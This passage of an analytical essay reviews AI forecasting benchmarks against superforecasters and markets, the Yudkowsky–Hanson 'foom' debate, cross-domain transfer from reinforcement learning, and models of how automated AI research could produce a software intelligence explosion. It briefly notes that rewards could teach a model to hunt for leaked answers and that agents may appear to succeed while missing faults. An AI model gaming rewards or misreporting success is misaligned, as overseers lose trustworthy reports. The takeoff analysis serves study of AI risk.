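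Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all come from one round in 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. One superforecaster adds in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

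Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on old human scores by giving humans and bots the same new questions. It compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
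| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The difference was far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

These tournaments are too small to show who is slightly ahead. Metaculus's spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation between questions, establishing a true difference of 1.25 at two standard errors would take about 850 questions.

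### Beating people and beating the price

A forecaster can match the best human forecasters and still be unable to trade profitably, because a trader profits only by making estimates that are more accurate than the market price. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current market probability before they answer, so the benchmark also tests whether they can improve on it.

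In August 2026, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price in *The Copier Line*. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while forecasters saw the price from ten days earlier. But a cruder comparison with the older price gives a similar result. About three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard would have scored at least as well by copying that price.

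On ForecastBench's 100-point scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models lost points by departing from it. Traders who depart from a price without good reason lose money in the same way, which may be part of why most models lost money on Polymarket in LiveTradeBench.

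The superforecasters and Cassi's system came close to a statistically significant lead over the market, with average Brier scores that were better by 0.017 and 0.022 respectively. Both leads are significant without the correction, which it is reasonable to omit because other people had singled out these two entries before Dominus ran the tests.

If those leads are real, they are large in trading terms. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs *m*, and the forecaster's probability *p* is correct. The forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is then

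$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m-o)^2-(p-o)^2\big]=(m-p)^2$$

An advantage of 0.022 means that the forecast and the price typically differ by √0.022, or about 15 cents on a $1 contract. Few professional traders have such a large edge. But most of these questions come from sites where nobody trades real money, so the prices may be easier to beat and beating them may earn nothing. Dominus also cites a *Financial Times* test in which the AI matched the market but didn't beat it on American interest-rate decisions, where far more money is at stake.

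### Practising on questions that already have answers

A question about the next quarter takes three months to resolve, but developers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved. If a model's training data ends in January, it can forecast events from February to June without knowing the outcomes, and a program can score each answer as soon as the model gives it.

The reward can simply be the Brier score with its sign reversed. If the true probability is *q*, the average reward for answering *p* is

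$$-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2$$

which is highest when *p* = *q*. The model therefore can't gain by exaggerating its confidence, and accurate knowledge earns a reward even if everyone else has it too. In a market, that knowledge would already be in the price and earn nothing.

Backtests also replay the past, but forecasting questions provide more usable information. When each event has a 70% chance of happening, it takes about 340 independent questions to show that a forecast of 70% is better than one of 60%, while it took 40,000 trades to detect the 0.01% trading edge considered earlier. Questions about an election, a drug approval and a company's sales also tend to have unrelated outcomes, whereas most shares rise and fall together.

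Resolved forecasting questions have the same limits as backtests. There is only one past to draw on, and answers can leak, especially if the model can search the web. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that scored 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Leaks at that rate are a small flaw in a test but a larger one in training, because the reward would teach the model to look for them.

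It is hard to say how much this kind of practice has contributed to recent progress. Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, claims in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that its Foresight-V4 performs close to superforecasters while running on a single graphics chip. The company has entered the model in ForecastBench, which will provide an independent check. In July, Torchcast, which combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, took the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Cassi's recent gains came instead from better ways of gathering and organising information. General models are also catching up without special training. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts them only about six months behind the specialised systems.

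### Which systems count as superhuman

No public evidence shows that any AI system is reliably better at trading in general than the best human investors. The prompted models mostly lost money or had results that luck could explain, and the trained ones have short or unverifiable records. The prompted models' failures show that skill in mathematics and programming doesn't automatically make a model good at trading. They don't refute the mastery claim, because those models never learned from their results.

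Computers have been superhuman at high-frequency trading since well before current language models. Much of that advantage comes from speed and engineering, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a system could learn other kinds of trading.

In forecasting, the best AI systems are about level with the best people on ordinary questions. Alexander goes a little further, writing that they "equal or beat" top humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first, though de Neufville works with one of the competing companies. But professionals had a narrow lead in the summer results, so it is too early to call AI systems "reliably better". Alexander also lists kinds of question on which nobody has yet tested the systems properly, such as how one event would change the chance of another, which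 investors have to judge all the time.

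## Does mastery of one fast domain carry over to the rest?

An AI system that mastered trading would change little outside finance unless its skill, or the method that produced it, also worked elsewhere. The same question came up in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero mastered Go. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued for years about "foom", a takeoff so sudden that one small project overtakes the rest of the world. They agreed on what AlphaGo Zero had achieved but not on what it implied for broader abilities.

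### The 2017 exchange

The argument that Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, puts forward has five steps:

1. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman in three days, with a simpler design than earlier versions and no human games to learn from.
2. It therefore used nothing that people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better than the versions that did.
3. Hanson expects gradual progress because each domain needs accumulated knowledge and specialised parts, which many companies build up over time.
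4. Go needed neither, so they are probably a weak barrier in other domains too.
5. Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, and no AI system had to improve itself along the way. Abrupt gains are therefore possible even without self-improvement.

Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo Zero isn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. But human players also knew all the rules and could play as often as they liked, yet they learned less in centuries than the program did in three days. In Go, at least, slow learning rather than missing information held people back.

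In his reply, Hanson mainly disputed step 4. He agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which finds the line that best fits a set of data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many such tools, and most of the work goes into managing the combination. Hanson expected researchers to find more simple tools, but he didn't think simple tools would be enough, so one more did little to change his view.

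In an earlier Overcoming Bias post about Go, Hanson compared a Go program to one firm's product and a general AI to a whole nation. A single invention can transform a product, but it rarely changes a nation's output much, because a nation does many different things. He asked those who disagreed for a dataset of software projects showing that AI innovations are unusually large and general.

Step 4 is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument. Go's rules are a perfect simulator, so a program can rediscover human knowledge by playing. In medicine, much of the knowledge came from watching patients over years, and a faster learner would still have to wait for new results. Hanson's position is hard to refute in advance, because he can count any success as one more tool until a system arrives that can do nearly everything.

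If Yudkowsky is right, simple general methods should keep replacing specialised knowledge, and one system should improve in many domains at once and perhaps get far ahead of its rivals. If Hanson is right, each success should stay mostly within its own domain, broad ability should require many separately built parts, and no team should stay far ahead for long.

### The record since 2017

AlphaZero fits Hanson's prediction, since DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game. Greenblatt's observations about "taste" and "judgment" in his essay for Redwood Research fit it too. He uses these words to mean making good calls when the right choice isn't obvious. He thinks AI systems have poor taste in many domains and that it improves much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. When he tried to automate small research projects, poor taste was the biggest obstacle. The system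 would make a bad choice or mistake a weak result for a good one, and he often made up for this by having it do far more low-value work.

Greenblatt suggests that taste comes either from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that it transfers poorly between domains. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, taste should lag wherever developers can't easily reward it. These are one experienced user's impressions. He also thought that unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026 might remove the obstacle.

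The way companies now build broad models also looks like Hanson's picture. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. Laboratories began with mathematics and code and have since added many other kinds of task, and creating good ones has become a bottleneck. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites one supplier who says an engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix one observed weakness in a leading model. Reed infers that AI systems get good at what they practise, and asks why companies would pay for such work if skills spread by themselves. One answer is that training directly on a task may be cheaper than waiting for skill to spread to it.

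The breadth of current AI supports Yudkowsky's view. A single general model can now write proofs, build software and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It can also do some paid work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the odds of success had risen about 27-fold in 13 months. Hanson had estimated in 2017 that, at past rates of progress, AI with abilities as broad as the economy might take centuries, which now looks much too slow.

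Neither set of facts settles the dispute. A model may do well in many domains because its skills carried over from one to another, or because its developers trained it on all of them. Language models also fit parts of both theories. They use one fairly simple design and one set of training methods for almost everything, as Yudkowsky would expect. But they start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which is the accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered essential and AlphaGo Zero did without.

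### Training on one domain and testing on others

Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model on a single domain and testing it on others. One of the most favourable results comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), in which Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on maths problems alone. Its score on AIME 2024, the American maths competition, rose from 13.0% to 55.7%. Its scores also rose on all eight tests outside mathematics, including from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

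The effect on other tasks depended heavily on the training method. When Huan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, it scored 52.0% on AIME, almost as high as with reinforcement learning. But its score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on following instructions and from 35.7% to 2.3% on spotting false statements. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less.

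Part of the favourable result probably has little to do with reasoning. The largest gain was on ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% before training to 65.4% after. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. The gap between the two untrained scores suggests that most of the gain came from how the model was prompted or how its answers were read, not from better planning. Without ACPBench, the average gain on the reasoning tests falls from 20.8 points across four tests to 9.5 across three.

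Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests. Qwen's score for using software tools correctly, for instance, fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming a little further but lowered its tool-use score slightly more.

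*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models that had undergone reinforcement learning with their versions from before that training. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied so much between models that both averages are only about one standard error from zero, but 12 of the 18 models got worse outside their training domains.

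In their results, models trained on mathematics improved at programming, and vice versa. Models trained on either or both lost only 0.27 points on average in law, medicine, finance and similar subjects. Hu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one domain at a time, and the maths-trained version again got worse outside mathematics. But a version based on Meta's Llama 3.2 gained 1.41 points there, so the loss isn't universal.

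The losses can be larger for agents that act over many steps. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on simulated household chores. Its success rate on chores rose by 47 points but fell from 34.4% to 15.2% on a simulated shopping site. They also took a model already trained on demonstrations and trained it separately on chores, shopping, box-pushing puzzles and laboratory experiments. Training on any one of these four tasks made the model worse at each of the other three.

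| Study | Model | Trained on | Change in that domain (points) | Changes elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | mathematics | AIME 2024: +42.7 | programming +10.9, science +15.1, instructions +0.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | mathematics | AIME 2024: +18.8 | programming +5.9, science +4.9, instructions −6.6, tools −8.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | mathematics | AIME 2024: +2.5 | programming +0.3, science −2.2, instructions −1.2, tools +9.3 |
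| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | mathematics | average +3.1 | average −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | mathematics | average +6.5 | average +1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | household chores | +47.2 | shopping −19.2, box-pushing +1.5 |

Training a model on games and puzzles sometimes improves its mathematics. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training a three-billion-parameter model on games raised its algebra results by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles helped with mathematics but had inconsistent effects on programming.

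All these models are small by current standards and were trained briefly. The largest laboratories may get more transfer, but Hu and colleagues found no sign of it in the larger models they tested. In those models, gains in the training domain grew faster than gains elsewhere.

### Why practice helps some tasks and harms others

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which methods a model chooses from those it already has. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and had another AI model sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers to that question, though the original might have used it in a larger sample.

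In their simplified theory, the chance that the trained model picks a method that works on a new task is

$$P = \frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Here *M* is the set of methods that work on the new task, *S* is the set that training favours on similar-looking tasks, and π₀ is the probability the model gave a set of methods before training. Suppose that before training a model uses algebra 40% of the time, exhaustive search 40% and rough estimation 20%, and that maths training favours the first two. The chance of choosing a method that works then rises from 40% to 50% on a new task that only search can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that only estimation can solve.

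The theory explains how the same training can help on some tasks and hurt on others. It also suggests that some losses are shallow. In one tool-use test, the original Qwen model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. The maths-trained version made the same request, but then generated made-up replies from the tool and repeated the call, so it failed the test. It could still make the request correctly, but it had picked up a habit that the test penalised.

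Pretraining seems to affect which domains benefit from training on others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science gain from such training, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gain little. It notes that the second group is rarer in pretraining text, so a model may have learned fewer useful methods there for later training to bring out. But in *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on other domains disturbed mathematics and science more than logic and puzzles. Scores in mathematics and science may be easier to both raise and lower.

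Developers can limit the damage that training on one domain does to performance in others. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the text the model read in half its practice attempts. A model trained this way on shopping tasks then completed 25.8% of household chores, compared with 17.0% without the added details and 21.9% before any shopping practice. Developers can also train a model on several domains together. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that an even mixture matched or beat training on each domain separately. A laboratory can therefore build a broad model by adding domains to the mixture, but it still needs tasks and rewards for each one.

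### Would markets teach more than trading?

According to Cheng and colleagues' theory, training against markets wouldn't necessarily give a model the understanding of the world that JonLuca hopes for. It would strengthen whatever methods had made money during training. Some of those would involve understanding companies and economies, but others, such as buying whatever rose recently, would not.

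The little direct evidence favours the second possibility. Training purely on Chinese returns didn't seem to help Sun and colleagues' model with American shares, though the test was short. A skill that doesn't carry over to another stock market is unlikely to include much general knowledge of the world. Two of the 18 models in Hu and colleagues' comparison had trained on financial questions with known answers. Both got worse outside finance and slightly worse at finance itself, but they are only a loose guide because they hadn't trained on market returns.

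Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well the prompted models in LiveTradeBench traded shares and how well they traded on Polymarket. There may be no general trading skill to transfer, but 50 days of results are so noisy that the correlation could be close to zero even if such a skill existed.

Forecasting gives JonLuca's idea better support. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 250,000 news articles into roughly 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give a short answer and the probability that it was right, using a reward that combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. Training improved the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration also improved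 on unrelated benchmarks.

The skill of judging how sure to be would plausibly carry over to other domains, because it is useful in almost any subject. But being well calibrated is different from knowing more. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run chance of rain every day is well calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow in particular.

Chandak and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because a model can get about half of them right with bad reasoning, which training would then reinforce. A bet on whether a share will rise has the same flaw. So although market training might make a model less overconfident, questions about events look like a better way to teach it about the world. A fair test would train one copy of a model on returns and another on questions about events, with equal computing power, and compare them on tasks unrelated to either.

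### If language models could teach themselves

Transfer would matter much less if a language model could learn each new domain by itself. AlphaZero kept improving as it trained without new data from people, and a group of mathematicians isolated for a month with pens and paper would also learn more mathematics. In the autonomous-learning scenario, someone finds a stable way for language models to learn like this in most subjects. A model could then improve in many domains at once, perhaps within days if it learned as quickly as AlphaZero did.

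The scenario assumes that a model can judge answers better than it can produce them. Suppose a share *p* of its answers are good, and that it accepts good answers with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*. If it then trains on the answers it accepted until its new answers resemble them, the share of good answers becomes

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, a model that starts with 20% good answers reaches 50% after one round, 80% after two and 94% after three. If *a* equals *b*, it does not improve.

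Consistent errors of judgement can ruin this process. Suppose 5% of the original answers are wrong but so persuasive that the model accepts them 90% of the time. Each round then multiplies their number relative to good answers by 0.9/0.8, and after about twelve rounds they outnumber the good ones. Go and formal mathematics don't have this problem, because the winner of a Go game is determined by the rules and proofs can be checked with Lean. The process could go wrong where answers are judged only by the model's own taste, which Greenblatt considers poor in many domains.

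The scenario also assumes that the method arrives suddenly. Researchers already have partial versions. For example, AlphaProof practiced on variants of an Olympiad problem while trying to solve it. If these versions improve step by step, developers will use each one as soon as it beats ordinary training, and progress will be spread over years. A jump would require researchers to find nothing that works well for a long time and then find something that works extremely well. Progress in reinforcement learning with verifiers since 2024 looks more like quick steps than one jump, but the evidence comes mostly from subjects where answers are easy to check.

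People who take the scenario seriously reply that current training is so wasteful that a large jump is possible. Someone who spent a week reading randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one word per second, never pausing or going back, would learn far less than someone who spent it following promising leads and rereading the confusing parts. Pretraining resembles the first approach. At one word per second, ten trillion words would take more than 300,000 years to read. Even sceptics accept that a model would improve explosively if it learned from that much material as efficiently as people do, but they doubt that anyone will reach that efficiency in one step.

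Reed makes a different objection. For most work, he argues, the information needed for practice doesn't exist yet. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but people who negotiate deals or run companies mostly leave descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A simulator can't fill the gap when the outcome depends on what customers will want, because nobody knows that until customers are offered the product. A model would have to learn it through real use, only as fast as customers and rivals respond. Yudkowsky's point about the centuries people spent on Go therefore doesn't apply to such work, because in Go the information was available from the start.

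### Weak results on hard-to-check work

A person who only asks whether each AI result is good enough to use can miss steady progress below that level, because most of the improvement in the parts of a task can come before the whole task often succeeds. Suppose a task has 14 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 80% per requirement, it completes the whole task about 4% of the time. At 95%, it does so about 49% of the time. People often argue that AI systems are still many years from doing work such as original research because their judgement is poor, but that judgement may be improving before the results are good enough to use.

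In one test, models released over about three years each had to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs argue about what digit an image shows and a third judges the debate. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but scores on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far from working that a checker would have had almost nothing to reward, so in 2023 the task might have seemed impossible to train on. Later models produced partly working versions, and the same list could then be used to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

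This is a single task that involved a lot of programming and had a published answer, so it can't show that models are getting better at choosing which experiment to run. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust long forecasts based only on today's failures, but not a reason to expect success soon. Greenblatt thinks taste is improving, but slowly. At the rate he saw in early 2026, he expected AI research taste to take at least several years to match that of top human experts.

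## Could AI research itself be the fast-feedback domain?

A program that gets better at AI research can improve the methods for training its successor, which can then improve them again. This loop needs no transfer from another domain, because the program's skill is building AI. Getting better at Go, by contrast, doesn't make a program a better learner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the end point of this loop, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and states that Anthropic hasn't reached it.

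The most direct argument from AI's rapid mastery of fast-feedback domains to an AI takeoff is that AI research is itself such a domain, so AI could quickly learn to improve AI. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that AI research has fast feedback, since only some of it gives quick, cheap results.

### What a laboratory can check quickly

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Much of the work with the fastest feedback is in the building phase. If an engineer rewrites a piece of low-level code to run faster on a chip, a program can run the old and new versions on small inputs and compare their outputs and speeds within minutes.

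A change to a full-size training run can look like the same kind of work but is much harder to check. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives the example of letting parts of a training system run without waiting for each other. This saves time but may make the model slightly worse, and finding out how much worse takes an expensive experiment. He is also unsure about building practice tasks for reinforcement learning, because it is hard to verify that a task is reasonable and nobody knows how much harm many flawed tasks would do.

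Choosing a research direction gives the poorest feedback. If a laboratory pursues one of three ideas and has a better model two years later, it still doesn't know what the other two would have produced.

The times below are approximate.

| Work | Time to a result | Cost of a check | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster low-level code | minutes | low | whether outputs match, and the speed |
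| Internal tools | minutes to hours | low | whether tests pass |
| Prompts and agent set-ups | minutes to hours | low to moderate | a benchmark score |
| Small training experiments | hours to days | low to moderate | the effect on a small model |
| Practice tasks for reinforcement learning | days to weeks | moderate | whether a model improves at those tasks |
| Full-size training run | months | very high | the quality of one model |
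| Choice of research direction | months to years | very high | the outcome of the chosen direction only |

Researchers often test an idea on a small model first and hope that it also works on a large one. The small model acts as a simulator, and as is usually true of simulators, its results don't always carry over. Some ideas help small models but do nothing for large ones.

### From faster coding to faster progress

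Greenblatt thinks that little of the research at AI companies both takes few resources to check and requires no new ideas. Most machine-learning experiments either take a lot of resources to evaluate or need judgement to design and interpret. He therefore expects that extreme skill at only the tasks that take few resources to check would speed up research moderately, and that companies would then quickly hit another bottleneck.

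A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows why. Suppose a research project takes one year, and AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster. That share now takes *s*/*k* years, the rest still takes 1 − *s*, and the pace of research rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+\dfrac{s}{k}}$$

| Share of the work that gets faster | Ten times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
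| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, the pace of research depends on how much of the work it can take over. Research would only go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, but ten times as fast if it did 90%.

The formula assumes that a laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work, but it has good reason to change that mix. If small experiments cost almost nothing, researchers would run far more of them and look for progress there instead of in large training runs. Greenblatt illustrates this with a deliberately absurd case, in which AI does easy-to-check tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than today at anything else. He thinks AI progress would then speed up massively, probably through a quite different mechanism from today's.

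He also describes two less extreme routes to a large speed-up. In the first, AI systems would get more out of expensive experiments than the best human researchers do. The effect would be massive and might amount to full automation, but it would require research judgement at least as good as those researchers have, and he thinks judgement is where AI is weakest. The second route is more modest and needs only mediocre judgement. People would supply the ideas, and AI systems would carry out months of work on their own. As he understands it, a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would still help a great deal.

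Training AI systems to use expensive resources well is difficult. If one practice attempt used as much computing power as a real research project, a laboratory could run very few attempts, and each would return only one reward. Greenblatt expects developers to train on smaller budgets instead, and thinks the skill might carry over to larger ones fairly easily.

### What OpenAI's figures show

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better delegation could explain some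 of the increase.

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

Ease of checking doesn't explain this difference well. Serving code seems easier to check, since a program can measure the new code's speed and compare its outputs with the old version's. If quick checks were all that mattered, agents should have done better on serving code.

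Part of the explanation may be Greenblatt's point that some software is easy to test but hard to build piece by piece. Code that serves a model to thousands of users often runs many processes at once, and it may be hard to tell from a failed test which part to fix. Monitoring, by contrast, mostly means reading measurements and noticing when something looks wrong. The monitoring tasks may also be easier, and an agent that misses a subtle fault can appear to have succeeded until someone finds it.

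Such figures may omit work that is hard to judge. For its September estimates, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's researchers also complain about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Those interviewed said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out only a few months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

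### A faster pace at Anthropic

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with each task weighted by how long people would need to do it. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind the figure.

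The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

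That is more than the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had predicted for 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The bottleneck formula suggests that the tasks Claude leads can't account for all of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which would require eliminating at least 42% of the work. Eliminating the 26% that Claude leads would raise the pace by a factor of at most 1.35. Either AI also speeds up much of the work that people lead, or the benchmarks exaggerate the gain.

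The benchmarks may be unreliable. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify part of the conclusion.

The index covers well-specified tasks, which tend to be easy to check. In a separate analysis of public models, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. AI progress could be accelerating mainly in skills that reinforcement learning can already train. Some of those skills are useful for AI research. However, METR found that AI could not yet make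 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

### When better software finds better software

A takeoff requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, so a one-off doubling of the pace isn't enough. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a takeoff could happen with a fixed amount of hardware, once AI can do all the work of AI research.

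The feedback loops in AI research run at different speeds. Better chips have to go through physical design and manufacturing before anyone can use them, while better software can run on the chips a laboratory already has. Some software improvements, such as a better prompt or better tools for a model, take effect immediately, but a new architecture or training method usually has to wait for a new training run.

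Forethought starts with the supply of labour. In 2025, the computing power needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But if the first fully capable systems needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency would then improve. Forethought estimates that it was doubling about every six months with human researchers, and suggests a rough doubling time of a month or two with automated ones.

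Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on which of two effects is stronger. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further doubling in efficiency takes more work.

Forethought illustrates the race with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to eight months, and within that time efficiency in the model grows without limit. Physical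 limits would eventually stop this growth, but nobody knows how far away they are.

The variable *r* is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and shows how long ten would take, which is a gain of about a thousandfold.

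| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 5 months |
| 2.4 | 33% shorter | 3 months |

These values of *r* span the plausible range from Epoch AI's study of image-recognition software, which Forethought uses as its main evidence. The study's middle estimate was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. Early work by Epoch AI suggested that *r* is at least as high for language models. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

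The evidence therefore favours acceleration but does not establish it. The image-recognition study measured how efficiently people could train models, while the simple model concerns how efficiently AI models run. The study also used the number of researchers in the field to measure research effort, although the average quality of their work may have changed.

Software progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. The pace also depends on how long the first doubling takes. With *r* at 1.4, ten doublings would take more than two years if the first took six months, as a doubling did with human researchers.

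### Limited computing power

A laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips can't run a million large experiments. If progress depends on experiments, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results. The measured values of *r* could hide this problem, because they come from years when researchers got far more computing power. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips.

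To see how much this matters, suppose the rate of research is proportional to

$$L^{a}\,C^{1-a}$$

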